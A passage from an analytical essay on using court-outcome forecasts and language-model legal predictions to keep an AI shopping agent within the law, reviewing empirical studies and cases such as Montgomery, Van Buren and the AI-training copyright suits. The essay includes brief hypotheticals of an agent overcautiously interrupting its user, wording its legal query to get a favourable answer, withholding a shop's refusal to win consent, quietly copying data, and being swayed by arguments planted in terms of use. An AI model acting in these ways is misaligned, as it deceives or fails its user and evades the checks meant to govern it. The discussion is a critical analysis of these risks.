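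Lera and colleagues compare the difficulty of cases using entropy, a measure of how widely a forecast spreads its probability. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three outcomes, the entropy is H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃). It is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80, which is close to the averages the researchers report at different stages of litigation.

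Property and real estate disputes had the highest entropy of the seven areas of law studied, followed by intellectual property and then business and corporate law. Tort cases, which concern wrongs such as careless driving, were by far the most predictable. Cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than cases between individuals. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI agents to learn respect for property from court records. If the shoe shop sued the company that made the shopping agent, both sides would be companies, and they would be arguing over who controls access to the shop's servers.

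### More information about hard cases

Lera and colleagues found that having more information mostly helped their forecasts where the outcome was already fairly clear. They compared their full model with a simpler one that had only basic facts, such as the area of law and the types of party. The full model was right for 61% of documents and the simpler one for 58%. For the easiest group of documents, the two rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time. For the hardest groups, they disagreed much more often and were right about equally often.

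Among cases of the same length, forecasts were no more certain near the end than at the beginning. Long cases were already harder to predict from their first filing.

One explanation is that the law gives no answer in the hard cases. If so, an agent facing an unclear case would gain little by researching for longer. Another explanation is that decisive information never reaches the public record, such as that a witness was unconvincing or one side was short of money. In that case, an agent that knew its user's circumstances might do better than the model did. Lera and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

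Information about the judge added little to these forecasts. This result may be compatible with Zambrano's finding, though the two seem to conflict, because French custody law gives the individual judge much more discretion than judges have in many American civil claims. Lera and colleagues also note that a judge's influence may already show up in the results of similar cases.

Location mattered more, as the model's accuracy fell to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained it on some states and tested it on others. This result suggests that a predictor trained on whatever records are easiest to get would be noticeably worse in places those records don't cover.

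### Losing a case without breaking the law

All these models predict how a case will end, but the agent has to determine whether an act is lawful. A party can win a case even if its act was unlawful, or lose even if the act was lawful.

Courts often decide cases without saying whether anyone's conduct was legal. In *NRC v. Texas*, one of the decisions in Stiglitz's test term, a lower court had struck down a federal agency's action. The Supreme Court reversed because the relevant statute gave the complaining party no right to take the matter to court. The model's label for the case is "reverse", and predicting that label correctly would not have told a forecaster whether the agency had acted lawfully.

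The labels in ordinary lawsuits are messier. Lera and colleagues count a case as a loss for the plaintiff if the court dismissed it, even on procedural grounds such as a missed deadline. Many private settlements are recorded only as dismissals, so they count as losses too. Earlier researchers estimated that about two-thirds of cases in two federal districts settled, roughly double the share in this dataset. Suppose the maker of the shopping agent pays the shoe shop to drop its lawsuit. The record may show only a dismissal, and a model trained on many such records would learn that automated logins are safe.

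A win for the plaintiff can be just as misleading. In many state courts, companies bring large numbers of routine claims against individuals who have no lawyer and may never respond, in which case the court rules for the company by default. Lera and colleagues suspect that many of their most predictable cases are like this, but they haven't yet separated them from the rest. Some of the forecasts that were right 97% of the time may therefore have been predictions that the defendant would not respond. An agent could learn from them that a certain kind of person loses in court, but learn little about whether that person did anything wrong.

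O'Keefe and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by excluding bribery and hidden evidence from an agent's forecasts. To exclude missed deadlines and absent defendants as well, a developer would have to relabel the records by what each court held about the conduct itself. Lera and colleagues propose something similar as future work, linking each forecast to the legal questions at issue. The resulting dataset would be much smaller, because settlements and cases that end on a deadline contain no holding about the conduct. Someone would also have to read the opinions and decide what each one held, which is sometimes contested.

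### Why judged disputes are unusual

Even perfect labels would cover only the disputes that reached judgment. In 1984 the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that these disputes differ systematically from the rest, because people tend to settle when they agree about who would win. Their argument is the best-known explanation of this difference, which is called the selection effect in litigation.

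Their argument concerns bargaining. Suppose a shop claims $10,000 from a customer and a trial would cost each side $2,000. The shop thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects $8,000 less its costs and won't accept under $6,000. The customer thinks the shop has a 30% chance, so she expects to lose $3,000 plus her costs and won't pay more than $5,000. They go to trial because no sum satisfies both. Now suppose the law is clear, so the shop puts its chances at 95% and the customer puts them at 90%. The shop will take anything above $7,500 and the customer will pay up to $11,000, so they can settle for any sum in between. In general, a dispute goes to trial if the gap between the two sides' estimates, multiplied by the amount at stake, is greater than the total cost they would save by settling. Large gaps are most likely where the law or the facts are doubtful.

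An invented example shows how much this can affect a predictor's measured accuracy. In 1,000 situations, someone might complain about what an agent did. The law is clear in 950 of them, and the predictor predicts 99% of these correctly. The law is unclear in the other 50, and the predictor predicts 60% of these correctly. Because most people don't fight over clear cases, only 2% of those reach judgment, compared with 60% of the unclear ones.

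| | Clear | Unclear | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Correct forecasts | 940.5 | 30 | 970.5 (97%) |
| Situations that reach judgment | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Correct forecasts among these | 18.8 | 18 | 36.8 (75%) |

The predictor is right in 97% of all situations, but a researcher who checked it against court judgments would report 75%. Unclear situations make up 5% of all situations but 61% of the judgments, so the researcher's sample consists mostly of hard questions. On equally hard questions, the predictor is no worse in court than outside it.

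### Evidence for the selection effect

Researchers used to test this theory by counting how often plaintiffs won, on the assumption that evenly balanced cases would produce a rate near 50%. Stiglitz explains that this is weak evidence because the rate would also be 50% if half the plaintiffs were certain to win and the other half were certain to lose. He looks instead at the probabilities his model gave before each decision. Most were in the middle of the range, very few were near certainty, and the average probability of reversal was 65%. This fits the theory if one accounts for the Supreme Court choosing its own cases, since the justices prefer to take those they think a lower court got wrong.

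The finding that harder lawsuits last longer also supports the theory, because easy ones leave the courts early. But Lera and colleagues found that settlement was most common at low to intermediate uncertainty, which the simple version of the theory doesn't predict. More than half the documents in that range came from cases that settled. Among the most predictable documents, only about a quarter did, apparently because the weaker side often gives up or never responds, leaving nobody to bargain with. Part of the pattern follows from how they measure uncertainty, since a forecast close to certainty is nearly always a forecast of a win or a loss.

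So the 2% in the invented example may be too low for some kinds of dispute. If 10% of the clear situations reached judgment, the measured accuracy would be about 90% instead of 75%. The size of the distortion depends on who sues and who answers the claim, and a developer can't work it out from the judgments alone.

### Acts that nobody litigates

Almost everything a shopping agent does resembles the 950 clear situations. It buys goods from willing sellers, and nobody sues. A low score on court cases is therefore no reason to think the agent would often misjudge everyday purchases. Similarly, an advertised accuracy of 97% would mostly reflect questions the agent could have answered without a predictor. In the invented example, the predictor makes about 30 mistakes in 1,000 situations, and 20 of them are in the 50 unclear ones.

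Training on judged cases can also make a model's probabilities inaccurate. Suppose shops won 45 of 100 judged disputes over automated logins. A model trained on these cases would start from a 45% chance that any such login is unlawful. If the agent then asked about a shop whose terms welcome software agents, the training data would contain no similar case, because nobody sues over a login that the shop invited. The model might still estimate a substantial risk. It could be perfectly calibrated on disputes that reach court and still greatly overestimate the legal risk of ordinary shopping. An agent that relied on it would keep interrupting its user over purchases that a lawyer would readily approve.

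An act that nobody litigates may still be unlawful, because people don't sue over wrongs they never notice or losses too small to justify a lawyer. An agent that quietly copied a few customers' details from each of a thousand websites might never face a claim. Court records omit acts like this just as they omit harmless purchases, so a forecasting model can't use an act's absence to determine whether it was legal.

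Large companies can also influence which disputes the records contain. A business that expects to fight the same issue many times can settle the cases it might lose and take the strong ones to judgment. If the big online retailers did this in disputes over automated logins, the published decisions would favour them more than the law as a whole does, and a predictor based on those decisions would pass the bias on to every agent that used it.

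A developer could assess the predictor better by taking a random sample of the agent's actions and asking several lawyers whether each one is legal. The lawyers would agree on the clear cases, almost by definition, and their answers would show whether the predictor handles ordinary conduct sensibly. Where they disagreed, the developer would still have to check the predictor against court judgments, and there may be very few of these for a new kind of agent.

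## Tests of language models as forecasters and interpreters of law

A shopping agent would probably run on a general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without a separate model trained on court records. Its developer could get a forecast by asking the general model how a court would rule. Such a model is trained on statutes, treatises and lawyers' arguments as well as court decisions, so it can at least attempt to answer a question that no court has faced.

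The same breadth makes the model hard to test. If a court ruled before the model's training data ends, that data may include the outcome. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in early experiments had memorised cases, especially famous ones. A fair test needs rulings made after the training data ends, and there are few of these for a recent model.

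### A term of Supreme Court forecasts

In *Predicting the Court* (2026), Stillwell and Harrington tested four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case the US Supreme Court decided after full argument in its October 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of their success in predicting individual votes reflected the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case.

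An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster only works out which side conservatives would favour and predicts that this side will win by six votes to three. In ten cases, the Court divides exactly this way five times, rules unanimously for the conservative side three times, and rules unanimously for the other side twice. The forecaster gets 69 of the 90 votes (77%) and eight of the ten outcomes right without considering any legal arguments.

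The four models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow and often technical grounds, such as whether the plaintiff had a right to sue. The term was not especially hard to predict. Nielson's impression, though not based on a count, was that most observers had predicted almost every case correctly. This suggests that people who followed the arguments noticed narrow grounds that the models missed.

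Knowing the justices' politics would help little in predicting a ruling on the shoe-shop login, because conservatives and liberals have no familiar positions on whether a customer's software may use her password. Developers have since released successors to all four models, and these newer models may make this mistake less often.

### Better reasoning without better forecasts

Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as public safety. Necessity is a standard, so the court decides much of what it means case by case.

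The researchers collected 30 cases published from April 2025 onwards and reported results for 22 of them. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts and asked it to explain whether the government had violated Article 10. In one version, they left the method up to the model. In another, they gave it a legal expert's step-by-step method, and in a third, they had it work out the steps from the court's guide to Article 10. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's and scored how thorough each step was.

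| Instructions to the model | Thoroughness (out of 5) | Rulings predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No method given | 3.95 | 18 of 22 |
| Expert's method | 4.45 | 17 of 22 |
| Method drawn from the court's guide | 4.22 | 17 of 22 |
| Always predict a violation | – | 17 of 22 |

The expert's method improved the model's reasoning but not its forecasts, which were barely better than predicting a violation every time. With only 22 cases, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement. But the model had several advantages that an agent would lack. The facts came from the court's own judgments, which causes the same leakage problem that affected earlier studies of this court. The researchers also gave the model a list of the precedents the court had cited in its reasoning. Some of the judgments were issued before the model's training data ended in August 2025.

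Raina and colleagues describe the model's analyses as complete in structure but shallow in substance, despite their fairly high scores. The students could grade only the model's written explanation. GPT-5.4 did more reasoning than it showed in its answer, and OpenAI does not release the text of that reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues want to know whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow the law, and a well-organised explanation is weak evidence of that. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5.5, before the study was finished.

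### Three products and one pending case

National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a small test of three legal AI products: Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Harvey, and LexisNexis's Protégé. The testers gave each product the same briefs and oral argument transcript from *Chatrie v. United States*. In that case, police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones near the bank, and the justices had to consider whether this violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. All three products predicted that the Court would reverse the lower court's decision, two by a vote of 5–4 and one by 7–2.

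The testers published these predictions in June 2026, before the ruling, so that news of the result could not influence the products. They acknowledge that one case, with one attempt per product, can't establish reliability. Even a correct prediction would be weak evidence of reliability, because someone who always predicts reversal would have given the same answer.

In *Chatrie*, fourteen of the appeals court's fifteen judges voted to uphold the trial court's refusal to exclude the location evidence. But the court split seven to seven on whether the police had carried out a search at all, with one judge not deciding. Some judges thought the evidence could stay in even if the warrant was defective, because the officer had relied on it in good faith. A predictor could therefore have been almost certain who would win and still have had no idea whether the judges would find the police conduct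 lawful. An agent needs a prediction about lawfulness, so its developer has to ask for that specifically.

### Changing the wording of the question

Some judges have consulted language models about the meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for injuries arising from his "landscaping" covered a child's injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He reasoned that models trained on text ranging from novels to comment threads could predict how ordinary people use language.

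Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers his car's accessories, and an accident damages the GPS navigator he kept in the car. The researchers put the disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Earlier researchers had asked 1,338 native English speakers in the United States about the same disputes.

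The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the driver was *not* covered, or swapped the order of two options. None of these changes affects who should be paid, but they could lead the models to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and some models reached that level only with certain wordings.

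These models are old by current standards, and the researchers measured the probability of the first word of each answer, so the models had no chance to reason first. Newer models that reason before answering may be more consistent. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) is also more favourable, concluding that models show "some genuine conceptual competence" in judging whether someone has broken a rule, rather than just repeating memorised answers. The two findings are compatible, since a model could understand a rule and still get a question wrong because it contains an extra "not".

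Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity. A shopping agent has such an interest, because a favourable answer lets it complete the purchase, and it also writes the question. To ask about the shoe-shop login, it could ask whether a customer may use software to log in to her own account, or whether a bot may enter a company's computers after the company has refused in writing. A developer could reduce the problem by fixing the wording in advance, or by having the agent ask in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the law is unclear.

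### When models agree and lawyers don't

A developer might also ask several models and look for disagreement among them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how this could fail. Three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a bar exam. Where the grading rules covered both parts of the assessment, all 29 graders broadly agreed. Where the rules did not cover how to interpret a point, the examiners split two to one between internally consistent readings. But 22 of the models gave grades in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the minority reading.

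An agent that consulted these models would have found near consensus on a question that divided trained lawyers. If it had treated the share of models favoring a reading as the probability that the reading was correct, it would have given 85% to one that two of three examiners held. Three examiners are too few to show how lawyers in general would divide, and grading an exam is different from deciding a case. Still, models trained on much of the same text may well share assumptions about "authorization", and consulting more of them would then make the agent more confident without making it more accurate.

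### The skill of the advocate

A court hears arguments before it rules, so a model that predicts or imitates a court has to respond to arguments too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a model's decision depends on who is arguing. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others read the facts and both sides' arguments and chose a winner. If the decision changes when a weaker advocate replaces a stronger one, the model is responding to advocacy, since the facts and the law are the same.

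Some influence from advocates is desirable. Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge who can't be persuaded hasn't given the parties a fair hearing, while one who always sides with the better advocate isn't exercising judgment. They don't treat the real court's majority as the right answer, because they chose cases on which competent judges disagreed. The experiment therefore measures the influence of advocates, not the accuracy of forecasts.

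Research has found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, are harder to persuade. It also suggests that models change their answers more readily on subjective questions than on factual ones. If the same is true in law, a model will be easiest to sway in unclear cases, which are the ones where an agent would rely on its predictor.

The shoe shop could take advantage of this by adding a confident legal argument to its terms of use, which the agent reads before logging in. The customer could do the same in her instructions. A developer might respond by having one model argue for the shop and another for the customer before a third makes the forecast. This would be closer to how a court hears both sides, but the forecast would depend partly on whether the two arguing models were evenly matched.

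### Recognising overruled cases

A forecast can also go wrong by relying on a decision that is no longer law. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave the models the full text of the later decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% correctly and GPT-5 71%, while the other three models did much worse. A typical mistake was to name only one of the two decisions that the Court overruled in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991).

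The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, allowing "unknown" as an answer. GPT-5 was right 178 times, wrongly said no 55 times and answered "unknown" three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 100 times and answered "unknown" 131 times. Gemini's errors would be less dangerous in an agent, because "unknown" can prompt it to check, whereas a confident "no" leaves it relying on an overruled case. Both models answered perfectly when the researchers asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but that question can be answered from the dates alone.

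On the first task, GPT-5 scored 82% for overrulings since 1954 but 35% for those before 1882, although only 17 pairs were that old. The experiment tests how well models read a long opinion, not whether they know which precedents still stand. Qwen3 scored 2% on the first task despite having ranked near the top of a test of long-document reading, so some feature of the setup may have interfered with its answers. All five models date from 2025 and have newer successors.

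This weakness is easier to fix than sensitivity to wording, because an agent could consult commercial legal databases, which already flag overruled cases. A flag is less useful when judges have narrowed or criticised a precedent without overruling it. Zhang and colleagues excluded such precedents because their status is ambiguous, but these precedents are common in unsettled areas of law.

### Models in the judge's place

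Other researchers have asked models to decide cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that others had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in an international war crimes case, and varies whether the defendant seems sympathetic and whether the lower court followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as did law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to act more like the judges, but none worked.

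*Silicon Formalism* tested GPT-5 with an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had designed for 61 federal judges. In the experiment, a car accident involves people and places in different states, and the judge must choose which state's law applies. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French summary of the study, Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota's standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. The experimenters varied whether the rule or the standard governed, where the accident happened, and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions.

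GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, lists the results for the judges and for other models:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

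The spread in scores is a reason not to generalise from one model to another. GPT-4.1 did no better than a coin toss, and OpenAI released GPT-5 only months after it. Even the highest-scoring models in the table now have successors.

Sympathy had no measurable effect on the judges this time, so it can't explain why they departed from the law so often. They may have preferred a result they thought fairer, misunderstood the doctrine, or taken less care over an imaginary case than over a real one. The experiment also can't show whether judges treat rules and standards differently, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as form. A judge who preferred to apply the law of the place of the accident would appear to obey Wyoming's rule and disregard South Dakota's standard. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also have been legitimate, since a standard leaves judges some discretion.

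### Following doctrine and forecasting judges

GPT-5 would have been a poor forecaster of these judges, because it always gave the legally correct answer and they gave it only 52% of the time. In two of the eight versions, every judge followed the law. If the groups were about equal in size, the judges in the other six followed it only about 36% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so a good forecaster would often have had to predict the legally wrong one in those six. Each group had only seven or eight judges, though, so the pattern might not recur with different judges.

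Posner thinks models stick to doctrine because they learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out the motives and institutional pressures that may also have shaped a ruling. He gave this explanation in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School describes in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Posner and Saran asked models to decide cases, not to predict what judges would do, so their results don't prove that such models must forecast badly. Someone who knows the correct answer can also know that judges often get it wrong. When Stillwell and Harrington asked for predictions, their models made nearly the opposite mistake, expecting ideological votes where the Court ruled on a narrow legal ground. The studies used different models and very different courts, so the contrast may not be reliable. But it suggests that a developer can't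 correct a model's forecasts just by telling it to be more cynical about judges.

It is also unclear whether an agent should copy judges' departures from doctrine. O'Keefe and colleagues exclude bribery from the forecast, and a defendant's likability has no more bearing on the legality of his conduct than a bribe does. Suppose judges would tend to favour the shoe customer because she is an ordinary person facing a large company. An accurate forecast would make the login look safer, while a model that followed doctrine would base its answer only on whether the shop's refusal counts. If the aim is to respect other people's property, the doctrinal model may be the better guide even though it predicts rulings less accurately.

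Posner and Saran see more value in the judges' behaviour, arguing that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students must also rank professionals above the model. That inference depends on the professionals being better at this task. In the war crimes experiment, they differed from the students by giving weight to how sympathetic the defendant was and little to precedent, and many people would not regard that as a benefit of experience.

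But doctrine can guide a model only as far as it gives an answer, and the accident experiment used questions whose answers its designers had assigned. Pruss and Allen argue that using a language model to find a text's ordinary meaning still requires discretionary choices, such as whose usage counts. In the shoe-shop case, even a model scrupulously faithful to the law would have to choose between the account holder's permission and the computer owner's refusal.

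*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) checks interpretations of contracts without relying on courts. The goal is to find the term the parties would have written, so the study compares interpretations with terms that real parties wrote. It finds that interpreters can recover the parties' intent from the surrounding context. A developer could use a similar test to see how well a model reads private agreements, including a shop's terms of use. But there is no known answer to compare with a model's reading of "without authorization", because Congress had not considered software shopping agents when it chose those words in 1986.

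## Property and consent disputes decided after people had acted

In November 2025 Amazon sued the maker of a shopping agent, and judges had to decide what the 1986 phrase "without authorization" meant for such software. Courts have also ruled, years after the event, on what a doctor should have told a patient, a police officer's search of a database, and the copying of text to train AI systems. Each dispute offers a rough test of prediction, because a careful lawyer could have made a forecast before anyone acted, and the later rulings give some idea of how much it would have helped.

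### Advice before a birth

On 1 October 1999 Nadine Montgomery gave birth to a son in a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, and diabetic women tend to have large babies. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), Supreme Court justices Lords Kerr and Reed put the risk that a diabetic woman's baby will get its shoulders stuck during birth at 9–10%. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk, although Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan thought that serious harm was very unlikely and that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and lack of oxygen during the twelve minutes McLellan took to free him caused cerebral palsy.

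Montgomery had accepted a vaginal birth without knowing the main reason to refuse one. Her claim depended on how much the law required her doctor to tell her beforehand.

The leading case was *Sidaway* (1985), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Scottish judges took it to mean that a doctor normally had to disclose only what a responsible body of doctors would disclose. A judge could insist on more where a warning was obviously necessary, and one law lord gave the example of an operation with a 10% risk of a stroke. But the law lords in *Sidaway* had given different reasons for their decision, and English judges were already moving away from the usual reading of it. In *Pearce*, an English case reported in 1999, Lord Woolf wrote that doctors should normally tell patients about any significant risk that would affect a reasonable patient's judgment. The General Medical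 Council, which regulates British doctors, had issued broadly similar guidance in 1998.

A careful forecaster in 1999 would probably have predicted that Scottish courts would side with McLellan. Other doctors were willing to testify that her silence was acceptable. Even when a diabetic woman's baby got stuck, it had about a 0.2% chance of nerve damage to its arm and a less than 0.1% chance of brain damage or death from a trapped umbilical cord. The forecast would have seemed correct for more than thirteen years, because Montgomery lost at trial in 2010 and on appeal in 2013. An English lawyer might have predicted the opposite, because in 2010 an English judge held that another mother had been entitled to hear about the same risk, and a leading textbook stated "with a reasonable degree of confidence" that English law required informed consent.

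All seven justices of the UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery in March 2015. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The justices had "no doubt" that McLellan should have told Montgomery about the risk in 1999.

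Someone who predicted the new test could still have got the result wrong, because Montgomery also had to show that a warning would have changed her decision. The trial judge found that it would not have, without mentioning McLellan's own evidence that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean. The Supreme Court reversed that finding too.

The forecast was most useful to a doctor who wanted to say nothing about the risk. A doctor who explained the risk would have been safe under either test, and she was already supposed to explain it under the 1998 guidance. Nobody mentioned that guidance to the Scottish courts, so a predictor would not have learned of it by training on their opinions.

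A shopping agent could be in a similar position if it asked the customer for permission to log in to the shoe shop but left out the shop's written refusal because it expected her to say no if she knew. Even if a forecast suggested that no court would object to the omission, the agent would have obtained her agreement by withholding the fact most likely to change her mind.

The justices knew that their test would make lawsuits harder to predict. Under the old test, it was difficult to win a case against a doctor whose respectable colleagues supported her. Now a judge has to consider what a risk would mean to one patient's life, which Kerr and Reed wrote "cannot be reduced to percentages". They thought that "a degree of unpredictability can be tolerated" to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. Forecasts may therefore be less useful for helping an AI system respect consent,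 since a court may adopt a less predictable rule because it protects consent better.

### A police officer's search

In 2015 Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He used the computer in his patrol car and his own valid login. His department's policy allowed searches only for law-enforcement purposes, according to UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. The man who paid him was working with the FBI, and prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

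Prosecutors relied on the phrase "exceeds authorized access", which Congress had defined as using authorized access to obtain information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain". Much of the argument concerned the word "so". The government argued that it covered the circumstances of the search, which meant that an officer entitled to look up a plate for police work was not entitled to look it up for cash. Van Buren argued that it referred back to the computer access described earlier in the sentence. On his reading, someone allowed to retrieve a record with his login committed no offence under this clause, whatever his reason.

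*Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* describes a significant debate over the phrase that had already divided the federal appeals courts. In 2010 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, upheld the conviction of a government employee who had looked up women he knew in a Social Security database. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the broad reading, partly because it could make it a crime for employees to play games on an office computer.

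In 2015, a lawyer could therefore have been confident, with good reason, that Van Buren's search would be a crime under this statute in Georgia but not in California. The Supreme Court's ruling was much harder to predict because, according to Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, the Court had never decided a case about the statute before Van Buren's.

The Georgia forecast was right at first, when a jury convicted Van Buren and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three (Wayne, 2021, *Supreme Court Rules in Van Buren v. United States*). Justice Barrett wrote for the majority, and Justice Thomas dissented with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. The majority worried about how far the government's reading would reach. According to the Congressional Research Service, that reading would have let terms of service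 and other private computer-use policies define the limits of a federal crime.

No forecaster in 2015 could have based a prediction on the views of the justices who would decide the case, because half of the majority joined the Court after the search. Gorsuch joined in 2017, Kavanaugh in 2018 and Barrett in 2020. Knowing the new justices' politics would not have been enough either, because the majority included three conservatives and three liberals. The models tested by Stillwell and Harrington got this kind of case wrong by expecting an ideological split.

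The Eleventh Circuit's view determined whether a person in Georgia faced prison over the next few years, although the Supreme Court's view would determine what the statute had meant all along. An agent that predicted the Eleventh Circuit's ruling would have refused to run the search, while one that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's ruling would have found no offence under this statute.

The agent that was wrong about the highest court would have behaved better, because selling police records is corrupt whether or not it counts as computer fraud. Other laws against bribery and the misuse of public office may also apply. A correct forecast about a single statute can therefore still mislead an agent. The agent has to ask whether the act would break any applicable law, which takes more work and gives the predictor more chances to miss something.

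The ruling also left open a question that matters to the shoe shop. The majority compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it declined to decide whether a contract or written policy can close the gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

### Copying text to train AI

Copyright is a form of property, and much of the recent litigation about AI concerns copying without the owner's consent. Ross Intelligence trained a search tool for lawyers on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, whose editors write short summaries of points of law called headnotes. Ross had no licence to use the headnotes. Anthropic and Meta later trained language models on large numbers of books, and both had downloaded many of their copies from pirate websites.

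American law permits some copying without consent as "fair use". Congress told courts to consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. It didn't say how to weigh them, so fair use is a standard in Kaplow's sense. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse part of a competitor's computer code. In 2023 the Court took a narrower view of when a new purpose excuses copying, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince.

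A careful forecaster would probably have leaned towards fair use when Ross copied the headnotes, before the Warhol decision, but would have had good reason for doubt. Ross was building a product to compete with Westlaw, whereas Google's book search did not replace the books.

The judge in the Ross case found the question hard even after hearing both sides. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a trial court, largely refused to decide the case without a trial because the parties disputed important facts. Seventeen months later, in February 2025, he revisited that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters, so even a perfect copy of his 2023 reasoning would have predicted that ruling poorly. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the 2025 ruling as the first time a US court reached a conclusion on fair use in AI training. According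 to LegalTech Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw’s Copyrights* (2025), Bibas found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and stressed that Ross was using them to compete with Westlaw.

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled within two days of each other on whether training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, because the model put the books to a very different purpose. He thought authors could no more object to competition from the model's output than to competition from schoolchildren taught to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company but rejected that comparison, because a model can produce far more competing text than schoolchildren can. He thought this competition would often make unlicensed training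 unlawful, but Meta won because the authors suing it had offered no real evidence of harm to the market for their books.

The judges also treated the pirated copies differently. Alsup separated the training from Anthropic's decision to keep pirated books in a permanent library, and held that the library was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, and didn't think that using pirate sites was enough to rule out fair use. The legal answer depended partly on which part of the process the judge examined, even though many people would call downloading a stolen book a clear case of taking property without consent.

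Suppose a predictor had given a 65% chance that a court would allow a company to train a model on copyrighted books. That figure would have combined uncertainty about how the company obtained the copies, whether it kept them, and what evidence the authors would bring, among other things. A developer could have changed some of these factors. Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books, and Judge Alsup held that this was fair use. Asking the predictor about each way of getting the books would have been more useful than asking about training in general.

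Meta won *Kadrey*, but Chhabria wrote that his decision did not establish that the company's training was lawful, only that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one. A model trained on a dataset that recorded the case as a win for Meta would learn almost the opposite of his view of the law.

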